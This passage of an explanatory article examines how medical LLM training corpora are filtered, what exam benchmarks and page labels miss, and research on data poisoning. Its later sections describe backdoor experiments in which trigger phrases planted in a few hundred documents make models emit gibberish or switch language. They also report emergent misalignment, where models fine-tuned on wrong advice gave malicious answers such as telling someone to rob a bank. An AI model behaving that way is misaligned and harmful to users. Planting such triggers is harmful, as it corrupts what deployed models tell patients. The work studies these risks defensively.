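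Some recent comparisons still favour medical training. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six medical models against their general counterparts and found gains on most of its datasets. It concludes that medical adaptation can be quite useful and predicts further gains from adapting the best general models. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with its medical version, MedGemma, at 4 billion parameters. MedGemma answered 53.3% of the 1,273 MedQA-USMLE questions correctly, 6.8 percentage points more than Gemma. Giving either model explanations from another medical exam to consult did not significantly help.

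*MedMeta* (2026) complicates that result. It asked models to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Language models acting as judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher than Gemma's when both relied on what they had learned in training. When both were given source material, neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference. The two studies are compatible if the effect of supplying text depends on how useful that text is. The right research papers often contain the answer, but explanations of other exam questions may not.

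Other researchers doubt that medical models have a general advantage. Medical models did not consistently beat the strongest general ones on *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test built on long patient dialogues over several hospital admissions. Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, call the belief that medical models are inherently superior a "specialisation fallacy". Their examples of medical models, such as BioBERT and BioGPT, are old and small, which makes the belief easier to attack. They are also promoting a method that steers a model without retraining it. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in daily clinical practice.

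The two sides mostly measure different things. Medical training tends to raise scores when a small model answers exam questions from memory, and it helps less when the model can consult good sources or has to connect facts across a long record. A hospital that must run a small model on its own computers for privacy may well benefit, but the case for adding filtered web text is weak for a developer with a strong general model. Even the favourable studies can't show how much a filtered crawl contributed, because they test finished products whose makers may have used question collections, images or other training besides web pages.

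### What multiple-choice exams leave out

The testing software that Essential AI and Doll and colleagues used for the exams does not have the model write advice. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted answers and selects the highest:

chosen answer = the option a, from A to D, with the largest p(a | question)

In principle, a model that assigned 2% probability to the right letter and 1% to each of the others on every question would get full marks, even though it would almost always write something else when generating text freely.

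The multiple-choice format matters most for doses. An exam question might ask how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 10 kg, and offer 15 mg, 150 mg, 500 mg and 1,500 mg. The usual single dose is 150 mg, and a model can pick it because the other numbers look wrong. When a parent asks the same question without listing options, the model has to produce the number and the unit itself, and should add how often to repeat the dose and when to stop. The exam also gives all wrong answers the same score, although 1,500 mg could damage the child's liver and 15 mg would do almost nothing.

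Advising lay people is also harder because they may leave out details that matter. A licensing question usually gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, because its writer has already decided what is relevant. A patient might write only "my chest feels tight, is it the new tablets?" To reply well, a model would need to ask about breathlessness and arm pain, and use words the patient understands. None of the five tests lets the model ask questions or grades its wording.

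The tests also provide little evidence of whether a model's advice on when to see a doctor is sound. Licensing questions often ask for the most appropriate next step, but they assume a doctor is already with the patient. Someone at home at midnight needs to know whether to call an ambulance or wait until morning. A test that doesn't penalize wrong guesses also gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. *MedLoCoMo* includes questions that a model should decline to answer, and the medical models differed widely on them. MedGemma, at 27 billion parameters, was good at declining, while Lingshu-32B failed.

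HealthBench is closer to real use than exams are. It consists of health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for marking the replies. In their follow-up study of eight Qwen models, Doll and colleagues used 180 of these conversations, most of them machine-translated into German. After the training, only two of the eight models scored higher than their original versions. These two also had the clearest exam gains, so better medical knowledge seems to help with conversations too. A language model marked the replies, and no physician checked the results.

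### Tests for harmful advice

None of the papers on these filtered corpora reports whether its models give harmful advice. Essential AI tested its models only on the five exams, which even a model trained on deliberately false medical text can pass. Felipe and colleagues built a small classifier to recognise unsafe text, but did not report testing whether the answers from the Llama model they trained were safe. Huang and colleagues' encoders don't write advice, but an encoder that misses a drug allergy in a patient's record could still cause harm.

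The German researchers came closest to measuring safety. In the first study, GPT-4.1 filled in a form for each answer that included a box for "bias or harm", but the paper discusses only other faults, such as invented facts and verbosity. For the follow-up, the researchers used five of the six aspects of answer quality in a published scheme, leaving out safety. They also say they did not evaluate refusals, so it is unknown whether the extra training made the models more willing to answer questions that they should have passed to a doctor.

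## What the labels cannot tell about a medical page

Anyone who wants to keep harmful advice out of a training set has to work from the information stored with each page, which is usually a web address, a crawl date, a subject, a document type and some scores from a language model. None of it shows whether a treatment works, who profits from the article or whether doctors still give that advice.

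Four of the eleven records shown from Essential AI's medical dataset are health articles for the general public. The labelling model gave all four the same main labels: "Reference/Encyclopedic/Educational", "Knowledge Article", "Basic Reasoning" and "Mostly Correct".

| Article | Publisher | Second document types | DCLM quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of biotin, a B vitamin | A company that offers medical treatments | Product Page | 0.047 |
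| Guide to mushroom supplements | A site with discount codes for a supplement shop | Promotional/Advertisement, Product Page | 0.220 |
| Beginner's guide to the keto diet (high in fat, very low in carbohydrate) | A member of a networking site | Promotional/Advertisement, Personal Blog | 0.179 |
| Whether weight-loss patches work | A magazine publisher, on Yahoo | Personal Blog | 0.039 |

The article on patches quotes three doctors and advises readers not to use the product. It has the lowest quality score of the four, while the advertisement for mushroom supplements has the highest. An abstract on anthrax antibodies in the same sample scores 0.083.

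### Truth

The keto article is probably the most dangerous of the four. Its author claims that the diet can reduce or eliminate a diabetic's need for insulin injections, and does not advise readers to involve a doctor. Some people with type 2 diabetes can lower their insulin dose on such a diet, but they need medical supervision. A person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin can die. The labelling model received only the article's text, which has tidy headings, definitions and an explanation of how the diet works.

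These records also don't match the medical rule in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, which requires a main correctness label of at least "Highly Correct". All four articles have "Mostly Correct" as their main label and "Highly Correct" as their second. The company's filter was looser in practice than the published rule, perhaps because it also accepted second labels or because a misplaced bracket let reference articles through without a correctness check.

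The instructions that Felipe and colleagues gave Llama for scoring TheBlueScrubs texts for safety did not define "medical safety and ethical standards". On the 60 texts that clinicians checked, Llama's scores rose fairly steadily with the clinicians' ratings of medical relevance, but less steadily with their ratings of safety. Llama also missed a small number of texts that at least one rater had scored as unsafe, though the paper does not give the exact number.

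Sixty texts are too few to measure how often Llama misses unsafe ones, because unsafe texts are rare. Felipe and colleagues give a breakdown for the cancer part of the corpus:

| Llama's safety score | Texts | Share of texts | Tokens | Average tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (4 or higher) | 3,030,109 | 90.1% | 10.6 billion | 3,500 |
| Neutral (between 2 and 4) | 270,878 | 8.1% | 0.8 billion | 3,000 |
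| Unsafe (2 or lower) | 60,713 | 1.8% | 0.35 billion | 5,800 |

If 1.8% of texts are unsafe, a random sample of 60 contains about one unsafe text on average, and a third of such samples contain none.

The unsafe texts are longer than the others, so their share of the cancer tokens, about 3%, is higher than their share of the texts. Their average length is well above the 4,096 tokens that Llama could process, so a dangerous passage late in a long text probably had no effect on its score. Some texts with low scores may not be dangerous, since the question combined safety with ethics and an article on assisted dying might score low on ethics alone. The 3 million texts that Llama scored as safe are a bigger concern. If it was wrong about 1% of them, the corpus contains another 30,000 unsafe cancer texts, half as many as Llama flagged.

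Felipe and colleagues trained a small classifier on Llama's scores to recognise unsafe text. Given one text that Llama scored as unsafe and one that it did not, the classifier ranks them in the same order 96% of the time. This measures agreement with Llama, so the classifier may well have learned to miss the same texts. The researchers planned to use such classifiers on FineWeb, a much larger web collection. *TheBlueScrubs v2*, the dataset they drew from it, has 544 million texts, 47 times as many as the first version. If 1.8% of its 144 million cancer texts are unsafe, that is about 2.6 million texts, far too many for clinicians to read.

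A text can also become unsafe because part of it is missing. Another record in Essential AI's sample is a clinic's article on ear pain from sinus infections. The section on when to see a doctor introduces a list of reasons, but the list is missing. The instructions for getting water out of the ear and the names of several diseases that the article describes are missing too. The software that converted the page to plain text probably dropped these parts. Essential AI has a label for missing content, but its medical rule does not use it.

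### Motive and origin

A page from a company that sells treatments can still be accurate. The biotin article comes from Nu Image Medical, which offers medical treatments, and much of it is careful. Its writers give the usual daily intake correctly and explain that deficiency is rare. They admit that the studies on brittle nails were small and that nobody knows whether biotin helps hair growth in healthy people. A line at the top names a doctor as the medical reviewer.

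The article is less careful about safety. It describes biotin as extremely safe even at 300 mg a day, 10,000 times the usual adult intake. It warns that high doses can distort thyroid tests, but doesn't mention that they can also distort tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors use troponin to detect heart attacks, so a falsely low result can lead them to miss one.

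The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2017 that biotin can interfere with laboratory tests. The FDA's *Biotin Interference with Troponin Lab Tests* lists 17 troponin tests whose makers had still not dealt with the problem. The University of Utah's pharmacy service mentions a report of one death after a falsely low result.

"Mostly Correct" is a fair grade for the biotin article, because its facts are largely right but its explanations are incomplete. However, an article could get the same grade whether what it omits is trivial or could lead to a reader's death. The labelling model also could not check whether the doctor reviewed the article, what she changed, or when. The stored text has the words "Last Edited" with no date after them.

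The mushroom guide is an advertisement that opens with a discount code and closes with an invitation to shop. Essential AI promotes its labels as a way to filter out advertisements, and the labelling model did label both of the guide's second document types as commercial. The filter kept the page because it checks only the main types.

Rejecting pages for their second labels would remove all four articles, including the one that warns against weight-loss patches. That article's publishers also have a commercial motive, since they may earn commission on some links, according to a notice at the top. The second labels are therefore fairly good at detecting commercial or personal pages, but they do not separate honest advice from a sales pitch.

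Republished articles make origin hard to judge as well. One record in the sample is an extract from a doctor's article on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, republished on the website of a firm that advises students on college applications. The stored web address identifies the firm, not the original publisher. Accepting only known medical websites would exclude this article but keep an advertiser's guest post on a hospital's blog.

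### Date

*Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) adds two labels to Essential AI's twelve. One of them, timeliness, is meant to capture how well a page's content will age. A large Qwen model labelled 14 million web pages, and a small model learned to copy its labels. The medical examples below are guesses at how the timeliness scale would apply.

| Level | Amazon's description | A medical page that might get it |
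|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly time-sensitive | Out of date within hours or days | Today's waiting times at an emergency department |
| 2. Predominantly time-sensitive | Out of date within weeks or months | A report on this winter's flu season |
| 3. Balanced | Particular events combined with lasting principles | News of a drug's approval, with an explanation of how the drug works |
| 4. Predominantly evergreen | General knowledge with a few dates | A treatment guideline that gives its year of publication |
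| 5. Completely evergreen | Scientific laws, history, general how-to guides | Instructions for using an inhaler |
| 6. Indeterminate | Too little context to judge | A fragment of a leaflet |

The label estimates how quickly a kind of text goes out of date, not whether a particular text already has. Medical advice fits the scale badly because it may hold for ten years and then change suddenly.

Until the early 1990s, many doctors told parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep. Researchers then linked that position to sudden infant death, and doctors now recommend laying babies on their backs. A page with the old advice may contain no dates and read like any other how-to guide, so a labelling model would probably label it completely evergreen. Withdrawing a guideline does not change the copies in a crawl, so their timeliness labels stay the same.

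Under Amazon's instructions, references to dates tend to lower a page's place on the timeliness scale. Selecting for timeliness could therefore favour an undated copy of a guideline over a copy of the same text that shows its year of publication and next review date, although the dated copy is much safer to use.

The label worked well for its intended purpose, finding useful pages among web text that a general quality score had ranked too low for normal use. Keeping only completely evergreen pages from the second-best tier reduced the model's error on a mathematics test by 11.8% and also helped on programming tests. Adding the same condition to a filter for education level and reasoning improved the result on MMLU, the only one of the five tests with medical questions, by just 0.8%. The mathematics result is a poor guide to medicine, because a correct proof does not go out of date as medical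 advice can.

A recent crawl date does not show that a page is up to date. The biotin article, which Common Crawl collected in May 2024, still describes the trials of biotin for multiple sclerosis as promising and not fully published. By 2020, reviews covering more trials had found no consistent benefit and some evidence of a higher risk of relapse.

Retracted papers may also get high grades for correctness. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which had suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but copies made before the retraction still look like ordinary medical research.

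Journal papers have identifiers that corpus builders can use to check for retractions, but builders do not always do so. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) describes HC4, a healthcare corpus of 35.7 million documents, almost all of them research papers and abstracts. The researchers used January 2024 records from OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that flags known retractions. The paper does not list that flag among the extracted fields, and none of the filters it describes removes retracted work. If one document in 2,000 had been retracted, HC4 would contain about 18,000 retracted documents. Web pages are even harder to check, because an abstract pasted into a clinic's blog may have no identifier.

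### Machine-written health pages

A language model probably wrote the mushroom guide. A line near the top suggests what the article's main picture could show, apparently an instruction that nobody removed. The guide describes its author in one passage as an anxious person who has never liked mushrooms and learned about the supplements from friends, and at the end as a renowned but unnamed mycologist with a doctorate and 20 years of experience. It still gives daily doses for four kinds of mushroom, and it warns that some mushrooms interact with medication but doesn't name any drugs.

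Essential AI's medical rule excludes pages labelled "Machine-Generated", but the company's examples of this type are placeholder and garbled text. Fluent machine-written pages look like knowledge articles or personal blogs, and the labelling model classifies them as such. Counting the pages labelled "Machine-Generated" would therefore greatly understate the number of machine-written pages.

The number of machine-written pages probably depends on when the pages were crawled. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Essential-Web includes crawls up to September 2024. All eleven records on display come from crawls between June 2023 and July 2024, although they are not a random sample. The first version of TheBlueScrubs should contain fewer machine-written pages because its source collection dates from 2023. A builder who keeps only recent crawls to get current guidelines will probably also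 collect more machine-written pages.

### Personal health details

None of Essential AI's twelve labels records whether a page describes an identifiable person. Felipe and colleagues present patient forums as a strength of TheBlueScrubs because the forums add everyday discussion that journals lack. People on these forums describe their symptoms, drugs and operations, often under a username they also use elsewhere. The paper describes no step to remove personal details. It points to Common Crawl's policies for compliance with GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and advises users of the dataset to be cautious.

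Essential AI's medical rule rejects most forum threads, which also protects some privacy. But the stored text of the keto article still includes its author's display name, home city and the date they joined the site. If a patient's account of an illness had a similar footer and the rule accepted it as a knowledge article, those details would be stored next to the diagnosis. Deleting names would not always be enough, because a rare disease and a small town can together identify someone.

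Clinical records can reach a crawl without the patient's knowledge. In 2022 an artist who uses the name Lapine found photographs from her own medical file in LAION-5B, a dataset of image links and captions drawn from Common Crawl. A filter that favours clinical vocabulary might rate a leaked discharge letter very highly, because such letters contain so much of it.

### Which patients the filters leave out

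A model trained only on accurate pages can still work poorly for some patients. Maslenkova and colleagues warn that most available health data is skewed by geography and population group, which can make a model less reliable for people in groups the data covers less well.

The researchers' own corpus, HC4, has a narrow range of text. Clinical guidelines make up about 0.03% of its 89.08 billion tokens. The researchers kept only English text, and only guidelines whose licences allow commercial use. They describe guidelines as documents from federal government agencies, so American advice probably dominates. A patient in Kenya or India may need different advice because the common infections and available drugs differ.

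HC4 comes mainly from journals, but the filters for web pages also remove some kinds of text more than others. The last column below is inferred from the rules, not measured.

| Filter | Text it thins out | People it may affect most |
|---|---|---|
| English only | Medical advice in every other language | Patients who don't speak English |
| Commercial licences only (HC4) | Guidelines whose publishers reserve their rights | Patients outside the United States |
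| Two subject codes, both from medicine or certain sciences (Essential AI) | Pages that connect medicine with psychology, law or social services | People with mental illness or addiction |
| A limit on listed "obscene" words (Essential AI) | Possibly pages on sexual health and gynaecology | Women, and people with sexually transmitted infections |
| High-school level or above (Amazon) | Leaflets in very plain language | People who find reading difficult |
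| Culturally universal content only (Amazon) | Vaccination schedules, emergency numbers, rules on prescriptions | Anyone who needs to find local care |

The last two rows come from Varshney and colleagues, who did not design their filters for medicine. In their tests, pages written for a general audience were less useful than pages at any other education level. Their best filter dropped such pages, required at least intermediate reasoning and completely evergreen content, and kept only 10.3% of the text. It would remove all four consumer articles above, but also a good leaflet that explains in short sentences when to take a child to hospital.

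The other label the Amazon researchers added is cultural specificity, which runs from highly localised to completely universal. National laws and policies are near the local end. Keeping only universal pages improved results in mathematics and programming but slightly lowered MMLU scores, which the researchers attribute to the loss of subjects such as law and regional history. Medicine could suffer in the same way, because the biology of measles is universal but the age at which children are vaccinated varies by country.

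More web text may not fill these gaps. *TheBlueScrubs v2* has 28 times as many tokens as the first version, and its classifier still marks 41% of them as cancer-related. Felipe and colleagues hope to add other languages if they find enough non-English medical text in FineWeb, but they are unlikely to find much because FineWeb is an English collection.

Maslenkova and colleagues also trained models on HC4 and on two general web collections, then had them complete sentences about people from different ethnic groups. The models trained on HC4 generally produced more neutral text, but this doesn't show that the corpus covers each group's illnesses equally well. Essential AI's labels can't show this either, because none of them records the age, sex, ethnicity or country of the patients in a text. A builder can use the labels to count pages coded for skin diseases, but not pages that explain what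 a rash looks like on dark skin.

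## What false medical text in the training data does to a model

None of the filters described above keeps out all false medical text, so developers need to know how much harm can be done by what gets through. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants false text where developers will collect it for training, to change what a model says. Researchers control the amount of false text in these experiments, whereas nobody knows how much an ordinary crawl contains.

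### The experiment with The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, an open collection of training text that combines web pages with sources such as PubMed, patents and film subtitles. They first located its mentions of 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that these topics came up more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of all documents.

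The researchers then sorted The Pile's sources by whether outsiders could add text without serious review.

| Class | Main sources |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Common Crawl, web pages recommended on Reddit, GitHub, StackExchange, Hacker News, film and YouTube subtitles |
| Stable | PubMed abstracts and papers, US medical grant applications, scientific preprints, patents, court opinions, books, Wikipedia |

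Most of the mentions came from PubMed. Amplyfi, a market intelligence company, says 27.4% of them were in vulnerable sources, which would be about 3.8 million mentions. These mentions are open to tampering but not necessarily false. The researchers counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, and Project Gutenberg's old books as stable because nobody can now corrupt a text published before 1919, although its medical advice may be badly out of date. By the same definition, every page in Essential AI's medical dataset is vulnerable, because all of it comes from Common Crawl.

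In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, researchers had a language model write false articles about ten topics in each field and kept the other topics as controls. They trained one model with 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text and six more on text that each included false articles from one field. In a further experiment, they used much smaller amounts of false articles, all about vaccines. The paper's supplement gives the training details.

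| | Three medical fields | Vaccines, lowest dose |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.3 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Training text | 31.4 billion tokens | 104.7 billion tokens |
| False share of all tokens | 0.5% or 1% | 0.001% |
| False tokens | About 160 or 310 million | About 1 million |

The two higher doses were shares of all the training text. TechSpot wrongly describes them as shares of the text on the chosen medical topics, which would make them far smaller.

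To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the opening of a passage, such as a disease name followed by "treatment", and reviewed hundreds of the completions by hand. Models trained on false articles wrote more harmful text about the attacked topics and, according to TechSpot, about medical topics that the false articles did not cover.

At the lowest dose, about 2,000 articles, the researchers found a statistically significant rise in harmful content. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes them as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase", and TechSpot puts the resulting rate of incorrect passages at just over 7%. The increase is almost certainly in percentage points, which means the rate started between 2% and 3%. A relative increase of 4.8% would be only a third of a percentage point, and the researchers would have needed tens of thousands of passages to detect it, but they reviewed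 hundreds.

The models trained on false text did as well as the others on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and two medical subjects from MMLU. Alber and colleagues concluded that the usual tests would not reveal the damage, and proposed checking a model's output against a database of medical relationships.

### How far the result reaches

The exam finding is weaker than it looks, because false text can hardly lower the score of a model that is already guessing. Essential AI's test model scored close to chance on MedQA-USMLE, even though it was nearly twice as large as the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on The Pile and was trained on more than ten times as much text. Those smaller models were probably guessing too, with or without false text. Even a capable model might lose few marks, since only a small part of a medical exam concerns any ten topics.

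The false articles replaced ordinary text, whereas false pages on the web add to it. This difference is a second possible objection, but it matters little. At the 1% dose, the false articles replaced only 1% of the ordinary text, chosen at random, so nearly all the correct text about each topic remained.

The concentration of the false text matters much more. At an average of 600 tokens per article, the 1% dose amounts to about 520,000 articles, or 52,000 for each attacked topic, counting repeats. The Pile mentions the average topic about 230,000 times, and these models trained on roughly a tenth as much text. By this rough estimate, their training data contained about two false articles for every ordinary mention of the topic, so some harm was to be expected.

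The result at 0.001% is therefore more informative, though it also comes from false articles that all concern one subject. Real errors are more numerous but spread across more subjects. In TheBlueScrubs, the cancer texts that Llama scored as unsafe hold about 1.4% of the corpus's tokens, or 1,400 times the 0.001% dose. But these texts cover many treatments, some may be unsafe without being false, and correct pages on the same treatments counteract them. The share of all tokens is a poor guide to the risk, because the effect of a false claim about one drug depends mainly on the other text about that drug.

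Some accounts misreport the experiment. The headline of Tangermann's article says that "the whole thing becomes compromised" at 0.001%, but by TechSpot's figure, more than nine in ten passages generated at that dose contained no incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, says that the harmful text came in response to adversarial prompts. The prompts were in fact ordinary openings, which makes the finding more worrying because a patient might well type something similar.

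The models were also small and had not been trained as assistants. They continued passages in the style of a web page, and nobody tested them on patients' questions. A large commercial model might be less affected by the false articles because it has learned more correct medicine, or more affected because large models need fewer examples to learn something.

### Whether the number or the share matters

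If n false documents have an average length of ℓ tokens and the training set has T tokens in total, then

share = nℓ / T

If the effect on a model depends on the share of false documents in the training data, an attacker needs more of them as training sets grow, but if it depends on their number, the same few work for a training set of any size. Alber and colleagues assumed that the share matters. According to TechSpot, they estimated that an attack like theirs on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, 20 times as many as in their own experiment.

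Eight months later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters for a different kind of attack. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before random gibberish. These documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the prompt.

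They measured the effect by perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

for a text of N tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the text is as hard to predict as an even choice among ten tokens at every step, so gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Result |
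|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The larger model had seen over 20 times as much clean text, which made almost no difference. The same pattern appeared when the researchers continued training an existing model, using a trigger that made it switch to German. It also appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually questions with the desired answers. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

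A trigger phrase differs from a medical fact in an important way, because no clean document contains the trigger. Suppose that a model reproduced exactly the frequencies in its training text. If F passages on a point are false and C are correct, the probability of a false statement would be

p(false) = F / (F + C)

For a trigger, C is zero, so p is 1 however much clean text there is, as long as the trigger appears often enough for the model to learn it. For a medical fact, C usually grows with the crawl. With 2,000 false passages on a vaccine and 20,000 correct ones, p is 9%. In a crawl ten times as large with the same 2,000 false passages, p is 1%. Real models do not follow the formula exactly, but it suggests that for well-known facts, the share of text on the topic that is false should matter more than the number of false documents.

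For obscure subjects, C may stay near zero. If only the sellers of a supplement write about it, most text on the subject is promotion, and a larger crawl may just add more promotion. This can happen without any attack. In The Pile, depression, stroke and blood pressure were among the most common of the 60 topics, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest, so drug advice may be especially easy to distort.

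*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review, seems to repeat the trigger result without this qualification. It lists 250 to 500 poisoned samples as enough to corrupt models for clinical documentation and diagnosis, with a success rate of 60% to 80%. Its sample counts and range of model sizes match those in the trigger experiments. If the figures come from those experiments, they do not apply to clinical uses, because Souly and colleagues tested no clinical task.

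Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and whether more complex behaviours need more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly answers the first question, reporting that trigger behaviour survived later training on clean data in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) qualifies the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters, at least in fine-tuning. Researchers trained models to answer someone called Michael in German. Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Some clean data strengthened the effect, but too much weakened it when there were few poisoned examples.

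### False facts without a trigger

Several experiments are closer to the medical case because the false text changes what a model says to everyone. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers made false text 0.1% of the training data, 100 times the lowest share in the vaccine experiment. This biased the models towards one side of factual and product comparisons, and the bias lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

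The balance between false and correct text on a point seems to matter, as the formula suggests. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the training of existing models on pairs of true and false versions of the same facts. When 50% to 100% of the versions were false, which the researchers call a moderate dose, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from correct to false, while general performance was maintained. Only a very bad crawl would have false information in half of its text on a basic fact about a common disease, but that share is quite plausible for an obscure supplement.

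Repeating a false fact across more documents makes a model more likely to believe it, but with diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. Qwen3-8B believed the false facts at a rate of 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. There was no sudden jump like the one between 100 and 250 documents in the trigger experiments.

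A model that repeats a false fact when asked may still not act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per fact. They trained matching copies on the same text with the true capitals. They then asked each model for the capitals directly and also used it in a game, where a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities. The rule used only the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities.

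| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after true training | False capital picked in the game, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Direct questions therefore overstated the effect on decisions, but they could also fail to reveal it. In a test with half as many false statements, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still preferred the true capital for some facts when asked directly. Those facts accounted for 12 of the 18 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Training on false statements also caused errors that weren't in those statements. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, but its choice of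 the false capital rose by only 10, so it often chose a third city. If the same is true of medical facts, a developer can't assume that a model that correctly answers a question about a drug interaction will take the interaction into account when it suggests a prescription.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained Qwen3.5 on a false statement about the spleen, which is a better test of whether exams reveal false text. The model's MMLU score fell by 8 points, but a copy trained on the true version fell only 0.2 points less. Most of the loss therefore came from the further training itself, which tends to make a model forget. Qwen3.5 was far more capable than the models trained on The Pile, so guessing by weak models probably doesn't fully explain why exams failed to reveal the false text in those models.

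A model trained on a false story can also repeat the story without the false number in it. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people over fire offences and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the false posts, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, often without the false number, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. For medicine, this suggests that a check on figures alone could pass a model that leaves out an invented rate of vaccine injuries but still describes the vaccine as dangerous.

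### Bad medical advice and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning a model on wrong medical advice can do a different kind of damage. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Some of the obviously wrong health answers were absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail.

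They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 prompts, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on correct advice did not cause misalignment, but every set of wrong advice did. When someone needed money, a model trained on wrong car advice told them to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage on average than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for medicine because subtle errors are the ones that filters and readers miss.

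The test was partly related to medicine, since about ten of the 44 prompts were about health. This overlap does not account for the effect, because the definition of misalignment excludes plain mistakes and the effect appeared after training in every field.

The researchers looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, including the rest of their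 behaviour.

### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the advice was wrong, whereas for insecure code the threshold was three-quarters. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the advice was wrong, although the model still passed the behaviour tests at that level.

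In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o and reported a much higher threshold for harm. For health, they report a noticeable effect on moral alignment only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong. However, they contradict themselves, calling the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant in the results section but writing in the conclusion that even 10% causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so benefits if developers fear bad data.

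The other data in the mixture may matter too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports negligible misalignment in two smaller open models fine-tuned on half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat. But misalignment may appear only in contexts that resemble the bad data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but gave some when the prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes. A medical model could likewise pass a general safety test and fail when a patient mentions a condition for which its training data was bad.

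The effect also varies greatly between models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to non-medical prompts 26.8% of the time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of 12 open models consistently became misaligned, and stopping training earlier prevented the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of what the model had learned about its task.

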